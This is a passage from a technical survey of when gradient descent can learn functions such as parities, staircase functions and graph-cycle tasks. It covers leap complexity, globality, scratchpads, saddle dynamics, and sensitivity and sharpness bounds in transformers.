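In their 2020 paper, Abbe and Sandon also proved a theorem in the opposite direction. If some algorithm can learn a class of functions to a certain accuracy in polynomial time, from polynomially many examples, then there is a polynomial-size network that SGD, using one example per step, trains to almost the same accuracy in polynomially many steps. The network's starting weights take polynomial time to compute and don't depend on the target function. Parities meet the theorem's condition because Gaussian elimination learns them.

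The starting weights make the network a small computer that runs the learning algorithm, and SGD writes to its memory. Some neurons act as logic gates. Their activation function is constant for inputs above 3/2 or below −3/2, and the weights always keep the gates' inputs in these ranges. The derivative there is zero, so SGD never changes the gates.

The network stores each bit of memory as the sign of a weight. Control neurons open or block the path from that weight to the network's output. When the path is blocked, the derivative is zero, so the bit keeps its value. If the output is wrong while the path is open, the update is exactly the size needed to reverse the sign.

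When the output is right, the loss and all its derivatives are zero, so the network can't store anything. Abbe and Sandon get around this by having the network guess each label at random while it collects data, and output the opposite of its guess. If the guess is right, the output is wrong, and the update stores the example with its correct label. If the guess is wrong, the output is right and nothing changes. The network therefore stores about half of the examples it would otherwise have stored.

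To learn parity, the network stores examples until it can write every new string as a combination of stored ones. It then computes the new string's label by combining their labels. For 50-bit strings, it needs 2,550 bits of memory to store examples and has to process about 100 examples during training. The construction still works with polynomially small noise in the weights, which is far more than the exponentially small noise that makes full gradient descent fail on parities.

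### Batch size and precision

Batch size matters because the gradient for a single example can contain a complete copy of that example, while an average over many examples mixes the copies together. *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning* (Abbe, Kamath and colleagues, 2021) showed that whether the copies can be separated again depends on how precisely training calculates the average.

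Suppose that every component of the gradient lies between −1 and 1 and that training rounds each component to a multiple of $\rho$. If the batch size $b$ is less than $1/(8\rho)$, SGD can emulate any algorithm that learns from examples, given a suitable starting network. If $b$ is much larger than $(\log n)/\rho^2$, SGD can do no more than a statistical-query learner. These theorems leave open what happens for batch sizes in between.

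Precision helps because it lets the learner recover individual examples. With batches of 100 examples, if the learner has the average of a yes-or-no property to within less than 1/200, it can calculate exactly how many examples have that property. It can count the examples that start with 1, choose a first bit in proportion to the counts, count the examples in a new batch that share this beginning, and continue bit by bit. Eventually only one example in a batch matches. For each remaining bit, the fraction of the batch that matches and has a 1 in that position is then either 0 or 1/100, so the learner can read off the rest of the example.

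With a precision of 24 binary places, this works for batches of up to about two million examples. Full gradient descent on a fixed training set has the same power if its precision is fine enough for the size of the set. So the difference between SGD and full gradient descent in Abbe and Sandon's theorems is partly a difference in arithmetic precision.

The blanket claim that SGD cannot find algorithms is therefore false. Any proof that it fails has to restrict something, such as the noise, the batch size, the precision, the starting weights or the set of possible targets.

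The positive theorems nevertheless have little bearing on training from random weights. In the emulation, the learning algorithm is already in the network before training starts, and SGD only records data for it. Random weights would almost never contain a working program for Gaussian elimination.

### Random starting weights

When the starting weights are random, Abbe and Sandon use symmetry to extend a theorem about random targets to a fixed target. If all the weights on the inputs are independent draws from the same distribution, renumbering the input positions doesn't change the distribution of starting weights. Training then has the same expected accuracy on every set of ten positions, so if it fails on a random set, it also fails on the first ten.

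The argument doesn't show that the parity of all 50 bits is hard to learn, because only one set contains all 50 bits and the cross-predictability is therefore 1. Statistical queries don't explain a failure here either, because a statistical-query learner with only one candidate can give the answer without making any queries.

Abbe and Sandon's 2018 paper includes an experiment on a parity of this kind. The inputs were pictures of a 13-by-13 grid in which each square was black with probability 1/2, and the label was the parity of the number of black squares. A network with three hidden layers fitted its 1,000 training pictures but did no better than guessing on new ones. This failure looks like estimation error, as in Paren's run with 2,400 examples, so it is weak evidence about gradients.

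### Why full parity depends on the starting weights

Two papers from the winter of 2024–25 explain why full parity is hard to learn. They fix the target and average over random starting weights, whereas the earlier calculations fix the weights and average over targets.

Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues (2024) found in *Learning High-Degree Parities* that the distribution of the starting weights can determine whether gradient descent succeeds. If each hidden weight is +1 or −1 with equal probability, a network with one hidden layer can learn the parity of all $d$ bits in a single step of full gradient descent. Only the output weights have to change, and on the order of $d^4$ hidden neurons are enough. If the weights come from a Gaussian distribution instead, noisy gradient descent on the same kind of network takes exponentially long.

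For example, with five input bits, a hidden neuron adds up five products of a weight and an input. Each product is +1 or −1, so the sum is 5, 3, 1, −1, −3 or −5. Flipping any bit moves the sum one place along this list and reverses the parity. The sum therefore determines the parity, up to a sign that depends only on the neuron's weights. ReLU removes much of this information by setting negative sums to zero, but a correlation with the parity of order $1/\sqrt d$ remains. The output layer can combine these correlations from many neurons.

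With Gaussian weights, each flip moves the sum by a different amount, and this regular alternation disappears. Shoshani and Shamir (2025), in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, bounded the remaining correlation. They considered the derivative of ReLU, which appears in the gradient and is 1 when a neuron's sum is positive and 0 otherwise. For Gaussian weights, its average squared correlation with a parity of $k$ bits is less than $6e^{-k/4}$. This bound is about 0.00002 for 50 bits and $10^{-21}$ for 200.

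From this they prove that noisy gradient descent with Gaussian starting weights fails on any sufficiently large fixed parity, including the full parity, unless the network or the number of steps is exponentially large in $k$. A network with $k+1$ hidden neurons can represent the same parity exactly. The result covers the case that the symmetry argument leaves open, although its constants are loose. For inputs of 2,000 bits, 1,000 hidden neurons, noise with a standard deviation of 1 and 10,000 steps, the theorem applies only to parities of more than about 1,820 bits. In experiments, networks fail at much smaller sizes.

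Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues also added Gaussian noise to the ±1 weights before training, to test how much their success depends on their exact values. For full parity, they prove that learning still works when the noise's standard deviation is at most on the order of $1/d$, and that it fails when the standard deviation is above some constant. Where learning stops between these values is an open question.

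In their experiments on 50 bits, networks with three hidden layers learned something when the standard deviation was 0.1 or 0.2, but on longer inputs they failed at these levels too. Success with ±1 starting weights seems to be a special case. Drawing the weights from −2, −1, 1 and 2 did not work, and neither did setting some of the ±1 weights to zero. Flipping a bit with a weight of ±2 changes the sum by 4, and flipping one with a weight of zero doesn't change it, so inputs with neighbouring sums no longer always have opposite parities.

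Their proof of failure uses gradient alignment, which they define as the average squared difference between the gradient for the true labels and the gradient for random labels, over random starting weights. The proof applies to a single target rather than a class of targets, and it does not require uniformly random inputs. If the gradient alignment is exponentially small, then under mild conditions noisy gradient descent running for polynomial time cannot do noticeably better than guessing.

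That theorem, like Shoshani and Shamir's main one, covers full gradients with added noise and a loss that rewards correlation between the output and the label. Practitioners usually train with small batches and other losses. For the hinge loss, a standard loss for classification, Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues calculated the gradient alignment of a single neuron on inputs of up to 40 bits. With Gaussian weights, the alignment appeared to shrink faster than any polynomial as the inputs got longer, and a few steps of training on random labels did not increase it. In their experiments with larger networks, which used the hinge loss and batches of 64, accuracy also fell as the starting weights moved further from ±1.

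## Functions that can be learned piece by piece

A hidden parity gives gradient descent almost nothing to work with, because a guess that includes only some of the right positions does no better than chance. Many functions are easier because the network can learn them in parts. With the bits again written as signs, compare two targets that depend on three of $d$ inputs:

$$f(x)=x_1+x_1x_2+x_1x_2x_3,\qquad g(x)=x_1x_2x_3.$$

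The second target, $g$, is a sparse parity. The first contains the same product and two more terms, but SGD learns it much faster.

In *SGD learning on neural networks*, Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023) use the gradient to explain the difference. Suppose there are 100 inputs and each weight of a hidden neuron starts with a size of about $1/\sqrt{100}=0.1$. For $f$, the gradient on $w_1$ is large from the start, because $f$ correlates with $x_1$ by itself. The gradient on $w_2$ is roughly proportional to $w_1$, and the gradient on $w_3$ to $w_1w_2$. So $w_1$ grows first, which increases the gradient on $w_2$, and as $w_2$ grows, the gradient on $w_3$ increases too.

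For $g$, the gradient on $w_1$ is proportional to $w_2w_3$, which is only about 0.01, and the gradients on the other two relevant weights are similarly small. All three weights have to grow together, starting from these small gradients. The gradients are still useful because the gradient on an irrelevant weight is even smaller, about 0.0001.

### Leap complexity

Any function of sign inputs is a sum of products like these, each with a coefficient. Put the products in some order and count how many inputs each one adds to those already seen. The *leap complexity* is the largest of these counts, in the order that makes it smallest:

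$$\mathrm{Leap}(f)=\min_{\text{orders}}\ \max_i\ \big|S_i\setminus(S_1\cup\dots\cup S_{i-1})\big|,$$

where $S_i$ is the set of inputs in the $i$-th product. The leap is 1 for $f$ and 3 for $g$. Functions with a leap of 1 are also known as staircase functions.

Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz conjecture that SGD needs about $d^{\max(\mathrm{Leap}-1,\,1)}$ steps if each step uses a fresh example. A step takes about $d$ operations per neuron, so the total time is about $d^{\max(\mathrm{Leap},\,2)}$. The table shows these powers for $d=100$, without the constants and logarithmic factors that the conjecture does not specify.

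| Target | Leap | Steps | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1+x_1x_2+x_1x_2x_3$ | 1 | 100 | 10,000 |
| $x_1+x_1x_2x_3$ | 2 | 100 | 10,000 |
| $x_1x_2x_3$ | 3 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| $x_1x_2x_3+x_1x_2x_3x_4x_5x_6$ | 3 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| $x_1x_2x_3x_4x_5x_6$ | 6 | $10^{10}$ | $10^{12}$ |

Adding the product of three inputs to the product of six makes the target about a million times faster to learn. Kernel methods, which use fixed features and train only the weights that combine them, need on the order of $d^6$ examples with or without the extra term.

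The conjecture covers fully connected networks with symmetric random starting weights. It assumes that the inputs are independent signs or Gaussian numbers and that the target depends on only a fixed number of them, and it excludes a few exceptional choices of coefficients. In 2022 the same three authors proved the leap-1 case for very wide two-layer networks. For larger leaps, their 2023 paper proves the conjectured number of steps only for two-layer networks with Gaussian inputs and targets that are sums of nested products, such as $x_1x_2+x_1x_2x_3x_4x_5$. The proof also assumes a modified form of SGD that trains the first layer before the second and keeps the weights from growing too large. In their experiments, ordinary SGD worked without either change.

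A matching lower bound holds for sign inputs. A learner that receives only noisy correlations with the label, a restricted kind of statistical-query learner, needs at least on the order of $d^{\mathrm{Leap}}$ queries. This bound doesn't apply to SGD on single examples.

In one experiment with $d = 100$ inputs, the target was the sum of $x_1$ and the products of the first 5, 9 and 14 inputs. The loss fell in stages, with a flat stretch before each new product. SGD found $x_1$ in roughly $d$ steps. The next two products each add four inputs and took about $d^3$ steps each, while the last adds five inputs and took about $d^4$ steps.

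The leap describes how long SGD takes to find the relevant inputs, but fitting the function can be a separate difficulty. When the inputs were 50 Gaussian numbers, a two-layer network quickly found the three that matter for $f$ but struggled to fit $f$, while a five-layer network did better. Fitting may be even harder if the number of relevant inputs grows with $d$. One example is the target $x_1+2x_2+3x_3+\dots$ plus a parity of half of these inputs. The single-input terms reveal every relevant input, so the leap is 1, but the network still has to compute a large parity.

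*Algorithmic Separation between Constant-Depth and Logarithmic-Depth Neural Networks* (2026) places staircase functions in a larger class, hierarchical staircase functions, in which each new piece may combine only a limited number of earlier pieces. The limit is two in a basic staircase, where $x_1x_2x_3$, for instance, combines $x_1x_2$ with $x_3$.

### Progress during the plateau

The parity of $k$ hidden bits has a leap of $k$, so it should be slow to learn but feasible when $k$ is small. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) tested this on parities of 2, 3 or 4 bits out of 10, 20 or 30. The networks included two-layer networks with 10 to 1,000 hidden neurons, single neurons with zigzag or sine-shaped activation functions, networks that multiply several linear functions together, and a simplified transformer. The experiments also varied the loss, the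 distribution of the starting weights and the batch size (from 1 to 1,024).

For every combination, at least a fifth of the runs reached perfect accuracy within 100,000 steps at one or more of the four step sizes tested, except that the transformer and the two-layer networks with only $k$ hidden neurons needed batches of at least 16. The transformer used Adam instead of plain SGD. The number of steps grew roughly like $d^{\alpha k}$, where $\alpha$ is a small constant that depends on the network, but it grew faster on longer inputs.

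In most of these runs, accuracy stayed near chance for a long time and then rose suddenly. Three results suggest that the networks were not searching randomly through sets of positions, although such a search would produce the same kind of curve and would also take a number of steps that grows like a power of $d$. A random search sometimes succeeds early by luck, but Barak and colleagues saw no early successes in a million runs. Runs with the same starting weights took similar times even with different examples. And if each neuron were guessing, a network a thousand times wider should learn about a thousand times faster, but networks with up to three million hidden neurons showed no such speed-up.

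The weights give more direct evidence. Those on the hidden positions grew steadily while the loss was flat, and the loss fell only after they had become larger than all the others. The largest change in any weight since the start of training also distinguished these runs from training on noise before the loss did.

This growth comes from a small difference in the gradient. In a ReLU neuron whose weights all equal 1, the gradient on the weight for position $i$ depends on how strongly the parity multiplied by $x_i$ correlates with the majority function, which indicates whether most of the inputs are +1. If $i$ is a hidden position, $x_i$ cancels and leaves a parity of $k-1$ bits. Otherwise, multiplying by $x_i$ adds a bit and gives a parity of $k+1$ bits. Majority correlates more strongly with the smaller parity, so the hidden positions get a larger gradient.

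For the parity of 4 bits out of 31, the average gradient is about 0.0025 in size on each hidden position and 0.0003 on each of the others. Barak and colleagues call this difference a *Fourier gap*. The gap is much too small to see in a single example, but a few hundred thousand examples are enough to detect it, and SGD accumulates it step by step.

A proof based on the Fourier gap shows that a two-layer network with suitable ±1 starting weights can learn the parity of $k$ of its $d$ input bits, for any fixed even $k$, from batches of about $d^k$ examples. Small batches and Gaussian starting weights also worked in the experiments, but the proof doesn't cover them. In exact calculations for 15 inputs, some draws of Gaussian weights had gaps of similar size.

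A simplified network shows why the improvement comes so late. It multiplies $k$ linear functions, each applied to its own group of inputs, and each group has one hidden position. If the steps are very small, the weight on each hidden position grows at a rate equal to the product of the other $k-1$ such weights. With three groups and equal weights $v$, this means $dv/dt=v^2$. Starting from 1, the weight reaches 2 at time 0.5 and 10 at time 0.9, and goes to infinity at time 1. To affect the answer, it has to outweigh the combined effect of the irrelevant inputs in its group, whose weights stay at ±1. With 10,000 inputs per group, accuracy passes 51 per cent only after about 97 per cent of the training time.

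### The globality barrier

Leap complexity assumes independent inputs, which rules out many reasoning tasks. In a list of links between points, for example, one link makes others more or less likely. Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *How Far Can Transformers Reason?*, propose a measure that works for any distribution of inputs. The *globality degree* is the smallest number of input tokens (symbols) that one must look at together to gain any useful information about the answer. Formally, it is the size of the smallest set of positions $S$ for which

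$$I\big(X[S],\hat P_X;\,Y\big)\ge n^{-c}$$

for some constant $c$. Here $Y$ is the answer, $X[S]$ contains the tokens at the chosen positions, and $I$ is the mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. $\hat P_X$ records how often each token occurs in the whole input. It comes free because a transformer can easily average over all positions.

For the parity of $k$ hidden bits out of $n$, with $k$ at most $n/2$, the globality degree is $k$. Abbe, Bengio and colleagues conjecture that a transformer of polynomial size with random starting weights can efficiently learn to do better than guessing if and only if the globality degree stays constant as inputs get longer.

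The "if" half looks doubtful in practice. The token counts include the number of 1s, which determines the parity of the whole string, so full parity has the lowest possible globality. Yet Chiang and Cholak trained transformers on full parity, as did Altabaa and colleagues, and both groups' transformers failed. These failures show that low globality doesn't make a task easy to learn fully. They don't refute the conjecture, under which a large enough network need only do slightly better than guessing.

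The evidence for the "only if" half comes from a graph task. In the first version, the input listed 24 random links between 24 points, and a transformer had to decide whether one given point could be reached from another. It passed 80 per cent accuracy after about 2,000 steps, but the evidence suggested that it was using the shortcut that points with many links are more likely to be connected.

The *cycle task* removes that clue by giving every point the same number of links. The links form either two separate rings of $n$ points or one ring of $2n$ points. The two points in the question lie in different rings in the first case and $n$ links apart in the second. Any $n-1$ links look the same in both cases, so the globality degree is at least $n$.

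Abbe, Bengio and colleagues trained transformers with 10, 25 and 85 million parameters (adjustable numbers) on this task, using 512 fresh examples per step. The number of steps needed for 95 per cent accuracy rose roughly exponentially with $n$. The smallest model failed to learn rings of seven points within 100,000 steps. It was probably deep enough, because the doubling method described earlier can follow seven links in three rounds.

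Training provably fails on a variant of the cycle task in which the input contains either three rings or one large ring. The theorem assumes full gradient descent with limited precision or added noise. It covers a case that cross-predictability does not, because cross-predictability applies to a class of many possible targets and the cycle task has only one. The general conjecture remains unproved in both directions.

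### Which scratchpads remove the barrier

Abbe, Bengio and colleagues prove, under similar assumptions, that gradient descent still fails on the three-ring variant when the transformer can write a scratchpad but training only checks whether the final answer is right. They conjecture that the same holds for every task with high globality.

The barrier disappears when the training data include useful intermediate steps. For parity, writing down the running parity after each bit lowers the globality degree to 2. For the cycle task, the scratchpad can list each point along the path from the starting point until the path reaches the other point or returns to the start. This version has a globality degree of 3 for rings of any size, and transformers learned it easily.

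However, the transformer that learned to write out the path didn't learn a general procedure. In a further experiment, all graphs had 24 points, but the path took 6 steps in the training examples and 12 in the test examples. The model soon became perfect on 6-step paths but failed on 12-step paths.

An *inductive scratchpad* fixed this by hiding all but the latest entry. At each step the model receives the original question and the current point, as if no earlier steps had taken place, and writes the next point. The input doesn't show how many steps came before, so the model has to learn a rule that works at any step. With this format, the model trained on paths of 6 steps also handled paths of 12.

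For parity, models trained on up to 30 bits with an inductive scratchpad worked on strings of up to 50 or 55 bits, depending on the random seed. For addition, models trained on up to 10 digits worked on up to 18 with one format, and models trained on up to 4 digits worked on up to 26 with another. All these formats needed changes to the input, such as random spaces between digits, and all still failed beyond some length.

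A transformer can also learn a long composition without a scratchpad if it is trained in stages. *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data* (2025) proves this for a task that requires following $k$ links. Each stage doubles the number of links, so reaching eight links takes four stages (one, two, four and eight). Each new layer needs only a single gradient step. Unlike ordinary training, the procedure in the proof fixes which layer learns at each stage.

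### Simple structure before complex structure

In the experiments on leap complexity, the loss stayed flat for long stretches because training was passing close to *saddle points*, where the gradient is zero but some directions still lead downhill. Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, explain why networks often pass through such points in order of complexity, measured by the number of active units (neurons in a plain network, attention heads in a transformer).

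When a network with one unit reaches its best weights, the gradient of the loss is zero. Adding a second unit whose weights are all zero leaves the network's function unchanged, and the gradient is still zero. This point is usually a saddle for the larger network, because giving the second unit nonzero weights could lower the loss. Training from very small weights can therefore behave like training a network with one unit, then two, and so on.

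In linear networks, the order of learning depends on the data. At first, the weights along each direction in the data grow exponentially, and they grow faster the more strongly that direction correlates with the output. If one correlation is twice as strong as the next and the weights start at 0.001, the weaker direction has reached only about 0.03 when the stronger one reaches 1. In attention layers without softmax, the order depends on the starting weights, because the heads grow at different times. Zhang and colleagues analyse the dynamics only for simple two-layer networks like these. For deep ReLU networks with small starting weights, Bantzis, Simon and Jacot (2026), in *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks*, prove a weaker form of this preference for a single direction. Along the best route away from the first saddle, one direction dominates the deeper layers, by a factor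 of at least 2 in the sixteenth layer.

This order depends on the optimiser. One optimiser, Muon, makes each update about equally large in every direction of a weight matrix. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) shows that with a simplified version of Muon, the network no longer has to learn directions or attention heads one at a time.

How quickly a network learns also depends on the distribution of its inputs. Ricci, Merger and Goldt (2026), in *A Fourier perspective on the learning dynamics of neural networks*, trained a two-layer network to tell pictures of cotton from pictures of lace. The network first used correlations between pairs of pixels and only later the more complex patterns that encode edges. They then studied a case in which only the complex patterns distinguish the two classes. If the $N$ pixels are uncorrelated and equally variable, a single neuron trained on fresh examples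 needs on the order of $N^3$ steps, or about 17 million for a picture of 16 by 16 pixels. With the correlations typical of natural images, the number can fall to nearly $N$, even though those correlations don't help to distinguish the classes. Step counts for independent inputs may therefore greatly overstate how hard it is to learn from natural data.

### From plain networks to transformers

Most of these theorems concern plain feedforward networks, and transformers differ from them in ways that can make learning easier or harder. Attention can pick out a few positions without a separate weight for each input. Han and Ghoshdastidar (2025) use this in *Transformers Provably Learn Sparse XOR with Polylogarithmic Parameters* to prove that transformers can learn the parity of two hidden bits with a number of parameters that grows like a power of $\log d$. A fully connected network needs at least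 on the order of $d$ parameters.

In Paren's experiments, where half of the bits were relevant, plain networks were still more efficient than the transformer. With 10,000 update steps, a plain network learned reliably on inputs of up to 16 bits when it had 8,000 training examples, and up to 22 bits when it had 80,000. The transformer did best with 8,000 examples, and it failed beyond 10 bits when it got fresh examples at every step. The comparison is not exact, because the transformer had about 35 times as many parameters and the two used different step sizes.

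More training helped the transformer but did not remove the effect. When every example appeared about 320 times, the longest input it learned rose from 14 bits with 2,400 examples to 20 bits with 240,000. Yet at 22 bits, it fitted 24,000 examples with an accuracy of 0.90 and 240,000 examples with only 0.77, even though it trained for ten times as many steps on the larger set. Paren suggests that more varied data make the useful part of the gradient harder to distinguish from noise, but does not test this. The theory of leap complexity assumes fresh examples at every step, the setting in which these transformers learned most slowly.

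## Where solutions sit in parameter space, and how much room they take up

If a network has a million weights, each setting of them is a point in a million-dimensional space. Theories of staircases and plateaus describe how training moves through this space. Other work studies how precisely the weights must be set to compute a given function, and what fraction of the space these solutions occupy.

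### Why sensitive functions need precise weights

Hahn and Rofin argue that a transformer can compute parity only with very finely balanced weights. Their argument starts from Hahn's 2020 result that attention dilutes each bit: without layer normalisation, flipping one changes the output by at most $c/n$, where $c$ depends on the weights. To compare this with what a function requires, they extend sensitivity to outputs that are not just 0 or 1:

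$$s(x,f)=\frac14\sum_{i=1}^n\big|f(x)-f(x^{\oplus i})\big|^2,$$

where $x^{\oplus i}$ is the string $x$ with bit $i$ flipped. If the outputs are +1 and −1, this is the number of flips that change the answer, which is $n$ for parity. A network whose output moves by only $c/n$ per flip reaches at most $c^2/(4n)$. With $c=10$ and $n=100$, that is 0.25 instead of 100.

Layer normalisation can make up for this by magnifying small differences between nearly equal entries. Hahn and Rofin take the largest magnification in each layer and multiply these together to get the *blow-up*. They prove that

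$$C\cdot E[\text{Blowup}^2]\ \ge\ \frac{as_n(f)}{\sqrt{n\log n}}-\frac{H}{n},$$

where $as_n(f)$ is the average sensitivity, $H$ is the number of attention heads and $C$ depends on the size of the weights. For parity, the right-hand side grows like $\sqrt{n/\log n}$, so either the weights or the blow-up must keep growing as strings get longer. For FIRST and MAJORITY it tends to zero. MAJORITY does need a growing blow-up on nearly balanced strings, where a single flip can change the answer, but these are a small share of all long strings.

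A large blow-up requires the entries of a vector to cancel almost exactly, and a small change in the weights upsets the cancellation. In the hand-built parity transformer, the answer for a string of 999 bits is the sign of a number about 0.0000015 in size, which layer normalisation then magnifies. A small weight change that adds 0.00001 to this number makes it positive whatever the parity. The same addition doesn't change the sign for 11010, where the number is 0.042. Chiang and Cholak had already noticed that a small change to one weight in their construction greatly increased the loss. Hahn and Rofin show that every transformer that computes a highly sensitive function has this problem.

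They measure it by the *sharpness* of a solution, the average squared change in the output when all the weights $\theta$ move a distance $\rho$ in a random direction:

$$S_{\rho,n}=E_x\,E_{\|\Delta\|=\rho}\big(T_{\theta+\Delta}(x)-T_\theta(x)\big)^2.$$

Here $T_\theta(x)$ is the transformer's output. If the outputs are +1 and −1 and the vectors have more than 12 times as many entries as the transformer has layers, the sharpness theorem states that

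$$\lim_{\rho\to0}\ \liminf_{n\to\infty}S_{\rho,n}\ \ge\ \liminf_{n\to\infty}\frac{as_n}{n}-L\,e^{-\Omega(d)},$$

with $L$ layers and vectors of $d$ entries. The last term is tiny for large $d$. The order of the limits matters. However small a weight change we choose, the bound applies once the strings are long enough.

| Function | $as_n/n$ at about 100 bits | At about 10,000 bits | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
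| PARITY | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| MAJORITY | 0.08 | 0.008 | 0 |
| FIRST | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0 |

A network that output 0 for every string, halfway between the two labels, would differ from the parity network by exactly 1 in this measure. So on long strings, a tiny random change makes a parity transformer about as bad as a network that always outputs 0. For MAJORITY and FIRST, the theorem gives no positive lower bound on sharpness.

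Hahn and Rofin trained transformers on strings of one fixed length at a time, from 4 to 30 bits, and measured the sharpness of the solutions in successful runs. For parity, sharpness rose steadily with length. For MAJORITY and FIRST, it was orders of magnitude lower and hardly rose. In 39 successful runs on 25-bit parity, sharpness rose rapidly just as the loss fell to zero.

Those 39 runs also show that training can reach a sharp solution. The theorem describes only the shape of the loss around a solution, so it cannot prove that training fails. It gives a stronger reason for failure on longer strings, because even the slightest deviation from weights that are right at every length causes errors once the strings are long enough. The theorem applies to transformers in which every position can attend to every other. Hahn and Rofin leave open whether it also holds for the transformers used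 in language models, where positions attend only backwards.

### The low-sensitivity bias

Transformers also tend to learn less sensitive functions when more than one function fits the training data. Hahn and Rofin labelled all 1,024 strings of ten bits at random, trained a transformer on 128, 256 or 512 of them, and used it to label the rest. The resulting functions were less sensitive than the original ones, especially after training on few examples. When new transformers learned all 1,024 labels of each function, the less sensitive functions had flatter solutions.

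Lintilhac and Shaikh (2026), in *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers*, use flatness to predict how well a transformer does on new examples. For targets that are sums of $\omega$ parities, each over $D$ bits, they build a transformer by hand and show that its sharpness, in a related measure, is at most of order $\omega D^3$. They assume that training finds a solution with smaller weights and lower sharpness than the hand-built one. In their experiments, both were about a hundred times lower in the trained solutions.

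A version of the resulting error bound that relies partly on measurements becomes informative at 8,192 training examples for ten two-bit parities on 20-bit strings. The fully proved version needs about two billion examples, although only about a million different 20-bit strings exist.

### Functions that random transformers never compute

Kövér and colleagues count the strings with sensitivity zero, where flipping any single bit leaves the answer unchanged. MAJORITY has 12 of these among the 32 strings of five bits, including 11110. FIRST has a low average sensitivity, but like PARITY and sparse parity, it has no such strings at any length, because flipping a relevant bit always changes the answer.

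Kövér and colleagues first analyse layer normalisation with the small constant $\varepsilon$ that standard software adds to the variance. One layer can then magnify differences by at most about $1/\sqrt\varepsilon$, or roughly 316 for the common setting of $\varepsilon = 0.00001$, which cannot offset a dilution of $1/n$ once $n$ is large enough. If the output must be at least a fixed distance above or below zero, no fixed weights can produce both answers correctly on long enough strings, even for MAJORITY.

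Their main theorem removes the constant. Suppose that a transformer has $L$ layers and vectors of $D$ entries, and that its weights are a uniformly random point in a bounded region. With probability 1, it has at least

$$n^{\frac{D-1}{2L}-5}$$

strings of sensitivity zero at every sufficiently large length $n$. With four layers and 129 entries, that is $n^{11}$.

The proof shows that a large blow-up is improbable because it requires all the entries of a vector to be nearly equal before normalisation. The probability that their standard deviation is below $\delta$ shrinks like $\delta^{D-1}$. When the entries are less close, the blow-up grows too slowly to cancel the dilution, so on long strings a flip moves the output by less than the margin. The probabilities of an exception at each length have a finite sum, so a random transformer almost surely has exceptions at only finitely many lengths.

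Functions with too few zero-sensitivity strings therefore occupy a set of measure zero, so a random draw has probability zero of landing on one. These functions include PARITY, sparse parity and FIRST, but not MAJORITY, whose number of zero-sensitivity strings grows exponentially. The bias comes from the transformer and does not just reflect how common such functions are. If we choose the answer for every long string by coin toss, about 37 per cent of the resulting functions have no zero-sensitivity strings.

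### From random weights to "unlearnable"

Kövér and colleagues conclude that such functions are "provably unlearnable". That goes beyond their theorem, which concerns random weights. They connect the theorem to training through Bayesian inference, which starts with a probability distribution over weights and updates it on the data. An update can't give positive probability to a set of weights that had zero probability before. They also cite theorems that relate the volume of weights that compute the target to how well a random network that fits the data will generalise. They report that the bias persisted in their trained networks, and that transformers trained on parity did not reach the right sensitivities.

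Gradient descent, however, updates weights, not probabilities, and it can reach sets of measure zero. *Learning the identity* (Arditi, Xie and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example in which a network multiplies its input by two weights and must return the input unchanged. Its solutions form the curve $w_1w_2=1$. A curve has no area, so a random point in the plane lies on it with probability zero, yet every plotted SGD run quickly moves onto it.

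Another reason the measure is zero is that Kövér and colleagues require one setting of the weights to work at every length. At any single length, if some weights give the right answers by a margin, all weights close enough to them do too, so the solutions have positive volume. The theorem is uninformative for short strings. At 50 bits, for example, $n^{11}$ is larger than the total number of strings.

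By the theorem, FIRST is as unlearnable as parity, but Kövér and colleagues' own transformers learned it reliably at moderate lengths. The theorem proves that random weights fail on long strings. This makes training unlikely to find a solution that works at every length, but it does not prove that any function is unlearnable by training.

### How the share of solutions shrinks with length

In *Exact-Solution Volume and Length Generalization in Transformers*, Zhu and Chiang (2026) limit every weight to a fixed range and calculate, for each input length $n$, the fraction of weight settings that give the right answer on all inputs of that length. Their transformers have one layer, one attention head and no layer normalisation, with attention scores multiplied by $\log n$. The position vector at position $j$ is $(j,j^2)$ for FIRST and INDEX. The networks for MAJORITY and PARITY get no information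 about position.

For every task except parity, they also trained these networks on strings of up to 51 bits and tested them on strings of up to 511 bits, about ten times the training length. Guessing scores 50 per cent.

| Task | Fraction of weights that solve length $n$ | Change from $n=10$ to $n=100$ | Accuracy at ten times the training length |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIRST | Constant | None | 100% |
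| MAJORITY | $1/(n\log n)$ | 20 times smaller | 82.6% |
| INDEX | $1/n^3$ | 1,000 times smaller | 59.6% |
| INDEX, modified network | $1/n$ | 10 times smaller | 85.1% |
| PARITY | 0 | Already 0 at $n=10$ | Not trained |

The third column applies the growth rates directly and ignores their constant factors.

For MAJORITY, the network has to place a threshold between two neighbouring counts of 1s, which differ by only $1/n$ as fractions of the string. The extra factor of $\log n$ comes from the scaling of attention. If 1s score slightly higher than 0s, the scaling turns the difference into a power of $n$, so the two scores have to be close.

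Parity has zero volume because this network cannot represent it. With $h$ neurons after the attention layer, the output can change direction at most $h$ times as the count of 1s rises, but parity reverses at every count. The table assumes eight neurons, as in the experiments. The zero volume in Kövér and colleagues' theorem does not depend on this limit, since the theorem also covers transformers that can represent parity.

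INDEX is the most informative case. The network must give the highest attention score to position $k$, for every $k$ that the input may name. Zhu and Chiang compare the score at position $k$ with the score $\Delta$ positions away:

$$g_{k+\Delta}-g_k=\Delta\,(2\chi k^2+\ell k+\phi)+\Delta^2(\chi k+\delta),$$

where $\chi$, $\ell$, $\phi$ and $\delta$ are combinations of the weights. This difference has to be negative for every $\Delta$ except 0. Ideally $\delta$ is negative and the other three are zero. Suppose that $\delta=-1$ and that $\chi$ is off by just 0.001. At $k=10$, the next position scores 0.79 lower than the right one, as it should. At $k=100$, it scores 19.1 higher, and the network looks up the wrong symbol. To work up to length $n$, $\chi$ must be within about $1/n^2$ of zero and $\ell$ within about $1/n$, and multiplying these gives $1/n^3$.

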